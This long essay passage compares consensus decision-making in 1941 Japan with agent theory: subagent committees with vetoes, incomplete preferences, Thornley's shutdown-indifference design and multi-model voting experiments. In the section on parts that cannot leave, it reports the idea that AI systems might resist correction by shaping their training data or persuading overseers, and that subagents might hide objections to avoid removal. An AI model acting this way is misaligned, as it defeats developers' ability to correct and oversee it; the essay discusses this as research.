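People can also agree on a text without agreeing on what to do. In 1941, several Japanese leaders could stop a decision. Moriyama explains in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* that the cabinet and the general staffs of the army and navy advised the emperor side by side, and the prime minister could not command either. One dissenting minister could block a cabinet decision and force the whole cabinet to resign. Unlike Koizumi, who dismissed his agriculture minister in 2005, the prime minister could not dismiss the dissenter.

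The government and the general staffs settled "national policy" at regular conferences. To avoid dissent, officials drafted papers that included both sides of an argument or postponed the disputed point. Moriyama calls the first technique *ryoron-heiki*, roughly "setting down both arguments together", in an article on the third Konoe cabinet, which fell in October 1941.

The paper of 2 July 1941 shows how this worked. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union ten days earlier. The army had always put defeating the Soviet Union first, while the navy firmly opposed a war in the north. Both wanted to expand south as far as they could without fighting Britain and the United States. The foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, had been demanding an attack on Singapore but suddenly argued for going north. The paper combined three aims: to settle the war in China, to advance south, and to resolve the northern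 question according to circumstances.

| What the paper provided | Why people could accept it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Japan would prepare for war with the Soviet Union and decide later whether to enter it | The army could start preparing, and the navy had not agreed to a war | Which circumstances would justify an attack |
| Japan would not shrink from war with Britain and the United States | It answered Matsuoka, who had taunted the army and navy for their caution | Whether they meant it, since most of their leaders were not ready for such a war |
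| If the United States entered the war in Europe, Japan would honour its alliance with Germany and Italy but decide for itself whether to use force | It kept the alliance without promising to fight | Whether Japan would fight |
| Specific measures would follow separately | Nobody had to give anything up yet | Nearly everything else |

People deciding whether to accept a text usually ask whether it forbids something they want or commits them to something they fear. A text that does neither can pass unanimously, and the easiest way to write one is to mention every option and choose none. Japan's army and navy no longer had to agree on whether to attack the Soviet Union, only that they would consider it if circumstances were favourable, which they could argue about later.

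The paper still had consequences, because it let everyone begin preparing. The army mobilised about half a million men for a possible northern war, and Japan stationed troops in southern Indochina. Most Japanese leaders expected a limited American reaction to the Indochina move, but the United States froze Japan's assets and in practice cut off its oil.

The paper also misled outsiders. Matsuoka telegraphed a shortened version to Japan's embassies, and American codebreakers deciphered it in August, just as Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe was proposing a summit with President Roosevelt. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, thought the telegram showed that Japan was talking about peace when it had already decided to expand southwards. Moriyama thinks nobody could have learned from the original what Japan intended to do.

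A conference on 6 September resolved to go to war if there was no prospect of a diplomatic settlement by early October. Supporters of war now had a deadline, but supporters of diplomacy could argue that a settlement was still possible. On 12 October, Konoe met four of his ministers at a private house. The archive JACAR reports that the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, said there was still room for agreement with the United States. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to withdraw troops from China, and the cabinet resigned within days.

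Tojo's own cabinet set a new deadline and went to war in December with much still undecided. According to Aizawa's *開戦期の戦争指導*, Japan's only approved war plan was a short outline for ending the war, adopted on 15 November. Officials had taken it from a longer draft that covered the whole war, and the leadership never approved most of the rest.

Historians disagree about how much this decision-making system explains. Hatano (2012), in *Who Moved Down to Pearl Harbor?*, gives more weight to particular army officers, including the chief of operations, Shin'ichi Tanaka, who gained power over decisions as the crisis deepened. Matsukawa stresses Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's determination to attack Pearl Harbor. He also lists older explanations, which blame Japanese expansion or American pressure, and a more recent one based on economic calculation. Japan's economic strength peaked in 1940–41, so waiting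 would have left it weaker.

Moriyama's account is compatible with Hatano's. If a paper permits two courses, officers who control the preparations can favour one without asking for a new decision. But vague wording alone can't explain why Japan chose war, because the same papers also allowed for peace. It is also far from certain that a majority vote would have prevented the war.

### Telling real agreement from apparent agreement

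An observer could separately ask each person who accepted a text what they will do next and what they can no longer do. In July 1941, some Japanese army planners would have described a campaign against the Soviet Union, and naval officers would have denied agreeing to one. If nobody can name anything that the text rules out, the group has probably not decided much. A clause that postpones a question is less worrying if it sets a date for settling the question and names the person who will do so.

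Drafts also help show whether the private talks dealt with people's objections. If they did, the final proposal should differ from the first in ways that an observer can trace to particular objections. If only the number of supporters has changed, the organiser may have supplied good arguments, but he may also have traded favours or worn people down. Some proposals should also fail during the talks. If none do, either the organiser has excellent judgment or his colleagues can't refuse.

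A secret ballot just before the formal decision would reveal hidden opposition, even if it weren't binding. The group should ask members whether they like the proposal and whether they would stop it if they could do so anonymously. A member who dislikes the proposal but wouldn't stop it is sincerely letting it go ahead, while one who would stop it but then consents openly does so only because others are watching.

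People's behaviour after a decision is harder to fake than stated agreement. Those who agreed usually get on with the work, whereas those who gave in may delay, ask for exceptions or reopen the question when a new director arrives. If one late objection quickly brings out several more, the earlier silence probably hid opposition.

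## Committees of subagents with vetoes

Economists often describe an agent by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Such an agent can rank any two options. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs unranked, and it can behave exactly like a committee in which every member has a veto, which brings a unanimity rule into a theory that mostly deals with single decision-makers.

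John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed this view in 2019. He and David Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members of such a committee would have good reason to give up their vetoes.

### An agent that keeps the pizza it has

Wentworth began by arguing that an efficient financial market has no utility function, even if every trader in it has one. Traders accept only deals that suit them, so what the market as a whole will accept depends on who owns what, which depends on earlier trades. This challenges the common view that anything as hard to exploit as an efficient market must be maximising some utility function.

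A simpler example is an agent that has no preference between anchovy pizza and mushroom pizza and keeps whichever it already has. A money pump would have to lead this agent through a series of swaps and back to its first pizza, with less money. That fails because the agent refuses to swap in either direction. It also fails with any agent that accepts only what it prefers, as long as its preferences don't run in a circle.

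*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses a "small improvement test" to tell indifference from a missing preference. If this agent has anchovy and the two pizzas have equal utility for it, it should accept an offer of mushroom with a free drink. If it refuses, anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom alone and mushroom with a drink, which is impossible because the agent prefers mushroom with a drink to mushroom alone.

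A committee of two would behave the same way if one member cared mainly about anchovy, the other cared mainly about mushroom, and any swap needed both to agree. Whichever pizza they had, one of them would veto the change. They would keep that pizza, just as a Quaker meeting that can't unite leaves things as they are.

### How many subagents it takes

Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can reproduce any incomplete preferences over a finite number of options if they contain no cycle. Each subagent ranks all the options, and the committee prefers one option to another exactly when every subagent ranks the first higher. The smallest number of subagents that can reproduce the preferences this way is called their order dimension. An agent that can rank everything has an order dimension of one.

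Suppose an agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. With two possible toppings there are four pizzas, and a committee of two subagents is enough. With three toppings there are eight pizzas, and the committee needs three.

Two subagents would not be enough. The agent doesn't rank a pizza with only mushroom against one with anchovy and pepperoni, so at least one subagent must prefer the mushroom pizza. That subagent likes extra toppings, so it also prefers mushroom to anchovy alone. It therefore can't be the subagent that prefers anchovy alone to a pizza with mushroom and pepperoni. By the same reasoning, pepperoni needs a third subagent. Three are enough if each cares most about one topping and uses the other two to break ties.

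Ten toppings can make 1,024 different pizzas, and ten subagents can represent an agent choosing among them. So a small committee can sometimes represent complicated preferences, though an infinite set of options may require infinitely many members.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell changed the example to show what such a committee gives up. They made themselves the two subagents, who have to share one pizza and value the toppings as follows.

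| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers, say three, to exchange their current pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If both dropped these vetoes, and the two changes happened equally often, they would end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

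John and David can sign a contract before any offers come. John gives up his veto over the change from mushroom to anchovy, which would leave him 1 worse off and David 2 better off. In return, David gives up his veto over the change from anchovy to pepperoni, which would leave him 1 worse off and John 2 better off. If the two changes are equally likely, both expect to gain. The committee can now rank every pizza, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

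The contract can be a bad deal for one of them if the changes are not equally likely. Suppose they will get only one offer, with a 10% chance that it is to swap mushroom for anchovy and a 30% chance that it is to swap anchovy for pepperoni. In all other cases the contract makes no difference. John's expected gain is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, but David's is 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.1, so David won't sign.

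Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for John and David to draw lots when they sign. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. The change from anchovy to pepperoni then has a 10% chance, the same as the change from mushroom to anchovy, so their overall chance of anchovy doesn't change. A 10% chance of mushroom becomes a 10% chance of pepperoni, and each expects to gain 0.1. Since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, these terms benefit both however strongly they feel about anchovy.

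Whatever the result of the draw, the committee now acts like a single agent. If David loses his veto, the committee has the complete ranking above. If he keeps it, the only unranked pair is pepperoni and anchovy, which can have equal utility without contradicting any other preference. In both cases, the committee's behaviour is consistent with maximising twice David's utility plus John's. That sum is 0 for cheese, 4 for mushroom, 7 each for pepperoni and anchovy, and 12 for sausage, so an agent maximising it would be indifferent between keeping anchovy and exchanging it for pepperoni.

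### From one contract to a single agent

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either of them. The preferences over pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are an example. They argue that whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, some randomised contract will shift probability from the worse option to the better one without changing the probability of the third.

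If the pattern occurs nowhere, the preferences fit a utility function. We can construct one by grouping together options that the agent doesn't rank against each other. If the agent prefers an option in one group to an option in another, it must prefer every option in the first group to every option in the second, because an exception would create either the forbidden pattern or a preference within a group. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utilities. So a committee that keeps signing contracts as long as they benefit everyone will stop only when it has become a single utility maximiser.

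This is close to Buchanan and Tullock's case against unanimity. John and David choose their rule before they know which offers will come, and each accepts the risk of some losses in exchange for more agreements. They decide in advance who will give up his veto on which questions, so they don't need majority rule, which couldn't settle a disagreement between two people.

Most economists deny that a real market behaves like one "representative agent". Wentworth and Lorell argue that if these economists are right, traders are missing contracts that would benefit all of them, and someone could earn a fee by arranging them. Such opportunities may well exist, but writing the contracts and explaining them to the traders might cost more than the contracts are worth.

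### What the contract needs

Wentworth and Lorell offer their argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous. It depends first on the contract being binding. Suppose the pair have mushroom, the last offer is anchovy, and John has promised not to veto it. He loses 1 by keeping his promise, and no later offer can make up for the loss. The neighbours who traded a roof for a lift faced the same difficulty. No promise is needed if a designer or evolution sets the committee's preferences in advance, because the subagents then have no veto to use.

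The deal also requires John and David to expect roughly the same offers. Suppose David believes the odds given above but John believes the reverse, a 30% chance of the change from mushroom to anchovy and a 10% chance of the one from anchovy to pepperoni. Each now thinks his own veto will matter three times as often as the other's. Each would come out ahead only if the other gave up his veto with more than one and a half times the probability that he gave up his own, which can't be true for both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might still make the deal work, because people with different beliefs can often find a bet they both like.

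Another problem is that the subagents look ahead when they sign the contract, but during trading they consider only whether the next pizza is better than the present one. Far-sighted subagents would sometimes accept a worse pizza to exchange it later. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth having even to someone who dislikes mushrooms. Its value falls as time runs out and changes with news about the vegetarians. Wentworth and Lorell think the argument would mostly still hold, but the contract would have to set a policy that depends on circumstances instead of one fixed ranking.

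Finally, the two have to agree on terms. In the example with one offer, both gain if David gives up his veto with any probability between one sixth and two thirds. David gains almost 0.15 and John almost nothing near one sixth, while John gains almost 0.3 and David almost nothing near two thirds. The contract needs both signatures, so either can hold out for better terms. It was supposed to remove Buchanan and Tullock's holdout problem from the individual trades, but the problem recurs in negotiating the contract. WTO members face a similar problem because changing the rule that gives each of them a veto requires everyone's consent.

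### Avoiding the loss without completing the preferences

The argument raised a problem for a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wanted to design AI systems with no preference between being switched off and being left on, so that they would have no reason to interfere with the switch. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, that design may not last.

Thornley and Petersen reply that an agent can avoid bad results without completing its preferences. The pizza committee does badly because it refuses every change it doesn't positively prefer. An agent with no preference between two options could equally accept the change.

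That freedom can leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent can't rank an apple against an orange, and adding a penny to either doesn't change that. It swaps its apple for an orange, then pays a penny to swap the orange back for the apple. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it has paid for an apple it already had. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) classes this as a non-forcing money pump, because the agent might equally well keep the orange, and the would-be exploiter would then have only traded an orange for an apple.

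Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing any option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. When the agent took the orange, it turned down the chance to keep the apple for free, so it must now refuse to buy the apple back for a penny. The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, because it has no preference between the orange and the apple at that price.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a formal rule of this kind from earlier work by Richard Bradley. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. Bradley's rule first removes every option that the agent likes less than another, then any option that the agent considers exactly as good as a removed one. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker, which requires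 the agent to choose an acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage.

Petersen proves that if an agent looks ahead and follows this rule, it never chooses a plan when it prefers another available one. Its preferences may be incomplete, but they must not contain a cycle with a strict preference at any step. The result also covers decisions that depend on chance.

In the pizza example, an agent that planned ahead could adopt the terms of John and David's contract as its plan. It would get the same improvement and could still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell have therefore shown that refusing every unranked change is wasteful, which is a weaker result than showing that incomplete preferences are wasteful.

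Petersen uses the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water to answer the objection that an agent committed to a plan behaves as if its preferences were complete. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. Someone who watches only one walk can't tell this mule from one that prefers hay. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the mule would go to any trouble to get hay instead of water, which is much like Thornley's question about the off switch.

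The answer is more complicated when options appear that the agent had never imagined, because its earlier choices can then restrict what the rule allows. Petersen finds that the rule can complete some of the agent's preferences only if new options appear, and that the number of options the agent can't rank against one another permanently limits how many it can complete.

### Whether past options should count

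Gustafsson thinks that rational preferences must be complete. He argues from the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should affect whether its choice is rational. Once the agent has swapped its apple for an orange, the free apple is gone, so paying a penny to get the apple back is no longer irrational. The mistake must have been the first swap. Gustafsson concludes that an agent should be cautious and avoid a choice that might leave it with something worse than the alternative and can't leave it with anything it prefers.

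He then describes a series of offers in which the agent loses money by being cautious. The agent starts with an apple, and accepting any offer ends the series.

| Stage | Offer | If the agent refuses | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the apple and pay a penny | Stage 2 | Accepts |
| 2 | Keep the apple and pay two pence | Stage 3 | Either |
| 3 | Swap the apple for an orange | Stage 4 | Accepts |
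| 4 | Swap the apple for an orange and pay a penny | It keeps the apple for nothing | Either |

The agent reasons backwards from the last stage. At stage 4 it has no preference between its options, so it might end up with an orange and a penny less. At stage 3 it can have the orange for nothing. It accepts, because refusing could lead to something worse and can't lead to anything it prefers. At stage 2 it is therefore choosing between the orange and an apple that costs two pence, and again has no preference. At stage 1, refusing might cost it two pence and can't bring it anything it prefers to the apple that costs a penny. So it pays the penny, although it could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all four offers.

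An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids this problem. If it refuses the free orange at stage 3, the rule forbids it from paying for one at stage 4. The agent knows this in advance, so it can safely refuse the first offer and count on keeping its apple.

Gustafsson has replied to Thornley that the agent has no reason to obey the rule at stage 4, because the free orange is no longer available and the agent's earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. The book makes the same point about plans. The agent planned not to pay for an orange because it could have had one free, and that reason no longer applies. Gustafsson adds that the wish to avoid money pumps can't justify the rule by itself, since an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences.

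This shows that the agent need not follow its plan at stage 4. But it has no preference between the two fruits on offer, so it need not abandon the plan either, and if it habitually does what it planned, it will keep its apple. Gustafsson's objection is therefore strong against the claim that incomplete preferences are rational, but weaker against the claim that a capable agent could have them without losing money. Thornley's design depends only on the second claim. Gustafsson, however, sees no reason to hold artificial agents to a different standard.

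In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly when tests like the one with the free drink reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that these tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and that one can even argue that the tests reveal one only when preferences are complete.

### Incomplete preferences without a committee

An agent may have incomplete preferences without having any subagents. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes him calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of utility theory's axioms. He doubted both that real people satisfy it and that they ought to.

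An agent can have several goals and still have complete preferences. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a shopper who cares about both apples and oranges may be able to rank every basket, while another may be unable to rank three apples and four oranges against one apple and seven oranges. Neither shopper needs to contain an apple-lover and an orange-lover who bargain with each other.

The mathematics doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences contains a committee. The 2026 paper on Aumann's problem represents such preferences by a family of utility functions, in which the agent prefers one option to another when all the functions agree. In general the family is uncountable, meaning that its members can't all be listed, even in an infinite sequence. Hardly anyone would conclude that the agent contains that many parts. Wentworth's committee likewise reproduces an agent's choices,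 whatever is going on inside the agent.

Choices can also hide gaps in people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers who collect human judgments for training AI generally make people choose one of two answers and don't let them say that the answers can't be compared. A fully rational person may then appear to reason badly. Someone who picks the first answer on Monday and the second on Tuesday might be careless, or might have had no preference on either day.

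Wentworth and Lorell also state their conclusion without subagents, saying that a system has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences. A single agent would find this easier than John and David do, because it has one set of beliefs and nobody to hold out against it. But it also has less reason to change its preferences, because it can plan ahead and take the better chance of pepperoni without deciding what it thinks of anchovy. The case for a contract is strongest when the subagents are real, have separate interests and can't just follow a common plan, but that is also when they are most likely to disagree about its terms.

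## Could the same conditions hold inside a composite agent?

The pizza contract makes a committee of subagents work by removing some of their vetoes. A composite agent might instead keep the vetoes and rely on the conditions that help human groups decide by consensus. Someone who wants to finish a report, get some sleep and see friends has to settle a conflict between those wishes most evenings, but it is unclear whether the wishes are separate parts, let alone parts that can block a decision. Nobody seems to have shown that a person or an AI system contains subagents with vetoes, so any comparison with a Quaker meeting or a Japanese ministry is mostly inference.

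### When subagents gain by joining

Shared values are the easiest condition to express mathematically. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability when the subagent acts alone, so it favours likelier outcomes. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

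The utility of the whole is the sum of the subagents' utilities, each multiplied by a weight β. Turning that sum back into probabilities gives a weighted geometric average:

log *P*(*o*) = β₁ log *P*₁(*o*) + … + βₙ log *P*ₙ(*o*) − log *Z*.

The weights add up to 1, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A subagent gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the composite agent's probabilities than under its own.

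With only two outcomes, joining can't benefit one of two subagents without harming the other, because the composite agent's probability for each outcome lies between theirs. If both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly gets it less often than it would alone. If they favour different outcomes, each gets its preferred outcome less often than it would alone.

Linear averaging has the same defect however many outcomes there are. It amounts to picking a subagent at random and letting it decide. Lee and colleagues prove that if any subagent gains from this, another loses.

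With three or more outcomes and a geometric average, all the subagents can gain. In an invented example, two pairs of subagents choose dinner. All four like curry best, and the members of each pair have equal weight.

| | Curry | Fish | Pasta | Change in each subagent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pair, first subagent | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Mild pair, second subagent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
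| Mild pair together | 0.634 | 0.183 | 0.183 | −0.07 |
| Fussy pair, first subagent | 0.6 | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | |
| Fussy pair, second subagent | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | |
| Fussy pair together | 0.979 | 0.010 | 0.010 | +0.07 |

For the mild pair, joining raises the chance of curry only from 60% to 63%. Each subagent's second choice falls from 30% to 18%, while its least favourite dish rises from 10% to 18%, which outweighs the extra curry. Each member of the fussy pair almost never chooses the other's second choice. Joining multiplies their probabilities, so fish and pasta nearly disappear and the pair have curry 98% of the time.

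A shared first choice is therefore not enough. The pair that gained disagree more sharply about fish and pasta, but their objections remove both dishes and leave the one they both like. A linear average would give them fish and pasta a fifth of the time each, and each subagent would lose about 1.66.

The fussy pair gain from joining because it makes them more single-minded, which is not the usual benefit of cooperation. A subagent acting alone has curry only 60% of the time, although by its own utilities it would do best to have curry every time.

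The model also has no vetoes. A subagent that would lose by joining can't refuse, and can't block a particular outcome. A probability of zero would work like a veto by making the whole product zero, but Lee and colleagues require every probability to be above zero. Their results can identify subagents with no reason to object, but don't cover what happens when one does object.

For some sets of subagents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Even when a subagent gains, its own parts may not, much as a party can benefit from joining a government while one of its wings loses. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution can result from combining two, three or any larger number of different subagents. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics which parts an agent actually has, and they accept that their subagents need not match anything identifiable inside a trained network.

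### Vetoes with a limited reach

A designer might try to keep the stakes small by giving each subagent a veto only over the things it cares about. In his essay *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, who helped develop the probability model, describes agents whose goals bargain like members of a coalition. He worries that such an agent could decay as organisations do when too many people have a say in every decision. One of his remedies is to draw clear boundaries between the subagents' remits.

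In the toy model, the boundaries could make a large difference. If each of 20 subagents would block 5% of proposals, only about 36% pass when all 20 have a say. If each proposal concerns just three of them, about 86% pass. Vogel thought ringi worked roughly this way.

But few important decisions stay within one remit. A new job affects a person's income, sleep and friendships, so several subagents could claim a veto over it. Someone also has to decide whose remit a proposal falls in, which gives them a good deal of power. Limited vetoes reduce the number of decisions a subagent can block, but they don't really make the stakes small, because each subagent keeps its veto where it has the most to lose.

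Ngo gives a reason to accept some of that drawback. A subagent may not understand a clever plan well enough to criticise it in detail, but may still be right that plans like it usually fail. An agent that had merged all its parts into one way of thinking might lose that warning.

### What could enforce a norm

A norm against blocking relies on repeated dealings, memory and punishment. Subagents that last as long as the agent have a long future together, so in the repeated game a subagent that blocks has more to lose from later punishment.

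Memory depends on the agent. A person can remember giving up a holiday for work last year, but a language model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier conversations unless its developers supply one.

Punishment is harder to imagine. One subagent would need to control something another wants, such as support for the other's next proposal. If it can withhold only consent, it can punish a block only by blocking something else, so the agent does even less.

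A designer could build in a penalty instead. If the penalty were so high that no subagent ever blocked, the designer would in effect have written a contract giving up every veto. A lower penalty would leave vetoes for serious matters, but could expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose one subagent prefers apples to oranges by 1, another prefers oranges to apples by 1, and the penalty for blocking is 2. A trader offers the agent an orange for its apple plus a penny. The apple-lover dislikes the swap, but not enough to block it. The trader then offers to swap back for another penny, and the orange-lover doesn't block that either. The agent ends up with its original apple and two pennies less.

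Full vetoes would have stopped both swaps. A contract like John and David's avoids the trap because it fixes in advance who gives way on which question, and its terms are consistent with each other. A norm based only on how much each member loses today lacks this consistency. Subagents that looked ahead might see the trap, or the agent could follow Thornley's rule and refuse any option worse than one it had already turned down.

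*Coalitional agency* considers what could make an internal agreement binding when nobody outside enforces it. Ngo's tentative answer is self-trust. An agent that breaks its past self's promises has less reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. He admits that a later self would be under great pressure to break a promise that rested on a mistake, and he leaves open whether a stable habit of keeping promises exists. Another problem is that self-trust benefits the agent as a whole, so a subagent that loses by today's promise and expects nothing from later ones would still have a reason to break it.

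### Time to talk

Negotiation inside an agent may take little time and effort. Subagents don't have to arrange meetings or win over reluctant managers in private, and those that share a memory don't need to explain the background to each other. But Ngo points out that the usual way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the agent can lie. Subagents would avoid this problem if they could inspect each other directly, though it is only a guess that they could.

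Some decisions leave no time for discussion. A driver who sees a child run into the road has about a second to brake. If the car keeps going until every subagent agrees to a change, deadlock is worse than almost any decision. The agent needs either a rule agreed beforehand or a subagent with authority to act alone. Switzerland made a similar exception during the Second World War, when its government ruled largely by emergency ordinance. However, a subagent with emergency powers would have a reason to treat ordinary situations as emergencies.

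Slower decisions can have the same problem if there are enough of them. An AI agent that takes thousands of small steps to complete a task can't have its subagents negotiate before each one. They could negotiate the plan and leave the steps to one subagent, but that subagent could then shape the result through details they hadn't discussed.

### Parts that cannot leave

Dissatisfied Quakers could leave, but subagents that share one body or one neural network presumably can't. Departures therefore won't reduce disagreement inside the agent, and a subagent can't win concessions by threatening to leave.

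Training can weaken or remove a part of an AI system without its consent. *Coalitional agency* treats this as an objection to its own view, because bargaining between goals hardly matters if developers decide how those goals change. Ngo replies that AI systems may eventually influence their training by producing the data, choosing how to explore or think during training, or persuading the people in charge. To developers, these would be ways of resisting correction.

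Removing a subagent may also be harder than it sounds. Lee and colleagues consider developers who give more weight to a helpful persona while keeping the system's overall behaviour close to what it was. If the increase is large enough and the developers don't reduce the weight of other compatible personas, some weight must shift to an opposed one. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small overall change, bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than just strengthening the helpful one. Both results are approximations within their model, not experiments on a trained system.

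The threat of removal could make an agent look more united than it is. When Koizumi dismissed the minister who wouldn't sign, the others could see that they might lose their posts if they objected. A subagent that could anticipate its own removal might similarly withhold its objections, and developers would then find less disagreement even though it persisted.

### A coalition or a single leader

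Wentworth and Lorell expect subagents to trade their vetoes until they act as one utility maximiser. Ngo doubts that the subagents would trust the result. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake as much as the last. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, the one with more weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest outside incentive can decide it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility the merged agent follows, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

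One critic replied that Alice and Bob should let the merged agent give cake to whichever of them is cheaper to supply. If each is equally likely to be the cheaper one, both can expect more cake than they would get from an even split of the budget. Ngo accepts this in an ideal case, but he thinks that in practice each would have a reason to lie about the costs, and the loser would want to leave the deal after learning that no more cake was coming.

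Ngo would rather have the subagents keep separate power under a procedure in which honesty is each one's best strategy. A familiar example is one person cutting a cake and the other choosing a piece. Subagents could also vote, or each take sole charge of one type of decision. None of these procedures requires unanimity, so his argument supports divided power more than it supports vetoes.

Another critic thought such a coalition would be unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and obey it. Ngo agrees that this could happen but thinks it would waste opportunities. Suppose each of two subagents has a plan worth 10 to itself and nothing to the other, and a compromise is worth 8 to each. Picking a leader at random gives each an expected value of 5, so both prefer the compromise. If the compromise were worth only 4, both would prefer the random leader. So the coalition's stability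 depends on how often good compromises exist.

Ngo compares the coalition to a democracy. He says countries often fall into dictatorship, but the ones that avoid it tend to overtake the rest. A third participant in the debate answered that democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century and might not remain so once AI can do most work. The comparison is also weak because countries compete with each other, while an agent that has fallen under one leader may have no rival to overtake it.

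### Consensus and voting among language models

Researchers can't yet observe subagents deliberating, but they can put several language models in a group. They usually give each copy of a model its own role, let the copies exchange messages for a few rounds, and use a program to apply the decision rule.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules in groups of three Llama 3 models playing different experts. The consensus rules required agreement from more than half, more than 66% or all of the group. With the smaller Llama model, voting scored on average 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus across three reasoning tests, but 2.8 points lower across three knowledge tests.

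Most of the voting advantage came from a set of murder mysteries, where the gap was 26.4 points. The small model had trouble following the instructions for those mysteries when using consensus. The larger Llama model followed them, and the big advantage did not appear. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority under the consensus rules changed the small model's score by no more than 2.3 points on any test, probably because the models agreed so readily. Groups using consensus finished in 1.42 rounds on average, compared with 3.38 for voting, but the experiment required voters to talk for three rounds first.

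*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of three whether given articles of Japanese law supported a statement. The table shows average accuracy over three years of test questions.

| Model | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models, but worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues think larger models correct each other's errors, while smaller ones adopt the first plausible answer. Their consensus rule required unanimity at first but accepted more than 66% agreement at the time limit, so two models could overrule the third. With Qwen3-32B, a single model answered three times separately, and its most common answer scored 90.0%, better than groups using either consensus or voting.

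None of the models in these tests stood to gain from a particular answer, so the groups were more like juries than like parties sharing a government.

### When the models have opposed interests

An earlier experiment, *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024), found a familiar trade-off between total utility and fairness. It gave three gpt-4o-mini models different tastes and let them divide three goods. After ten rounds, groups deciding by majority reached 80% of the highest possible total utility, while groups requiring unanimity reached 48%. Unanimity was fairer, with the worst-off member getting 88% as much utility as the best-off, compared with 64% under majority rule. But under unanimity the division stayed the same in 93% of rounds, so some of that fairness may come from groups that hardly traded.

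In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), groups of three models planned a trip in 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict between their preferences. As conflict increased, the groups reached consensus less often and more participants ended up dissatisfied.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) looked at what happened before the vote. Three copies of a model each represented a group, and one made a single final offer. When GPT-4.1 played games with opposed interests, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, but both benefited all three groups.

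A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then played 60 games under unanimity. In one game, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the offer failed. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71, the second representative voted no, and the groups got the fallback points. Judged by the vote alone, the second representative would seem to have obstructed the group, although it had asked for a plan that was better for all three than a failed offer.

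The representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would help every group in all 60 games, but the proposer put one to the vote in only six. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Even that is unimpressive, since picking one of the four plans at random would have produced a mutual gain half the time. Every offer that helped everyone passed, and the representative whose group was threatened rejected every offer that would have harmed it. The vetoes worked well, and the missed agreements came from bad proposals.

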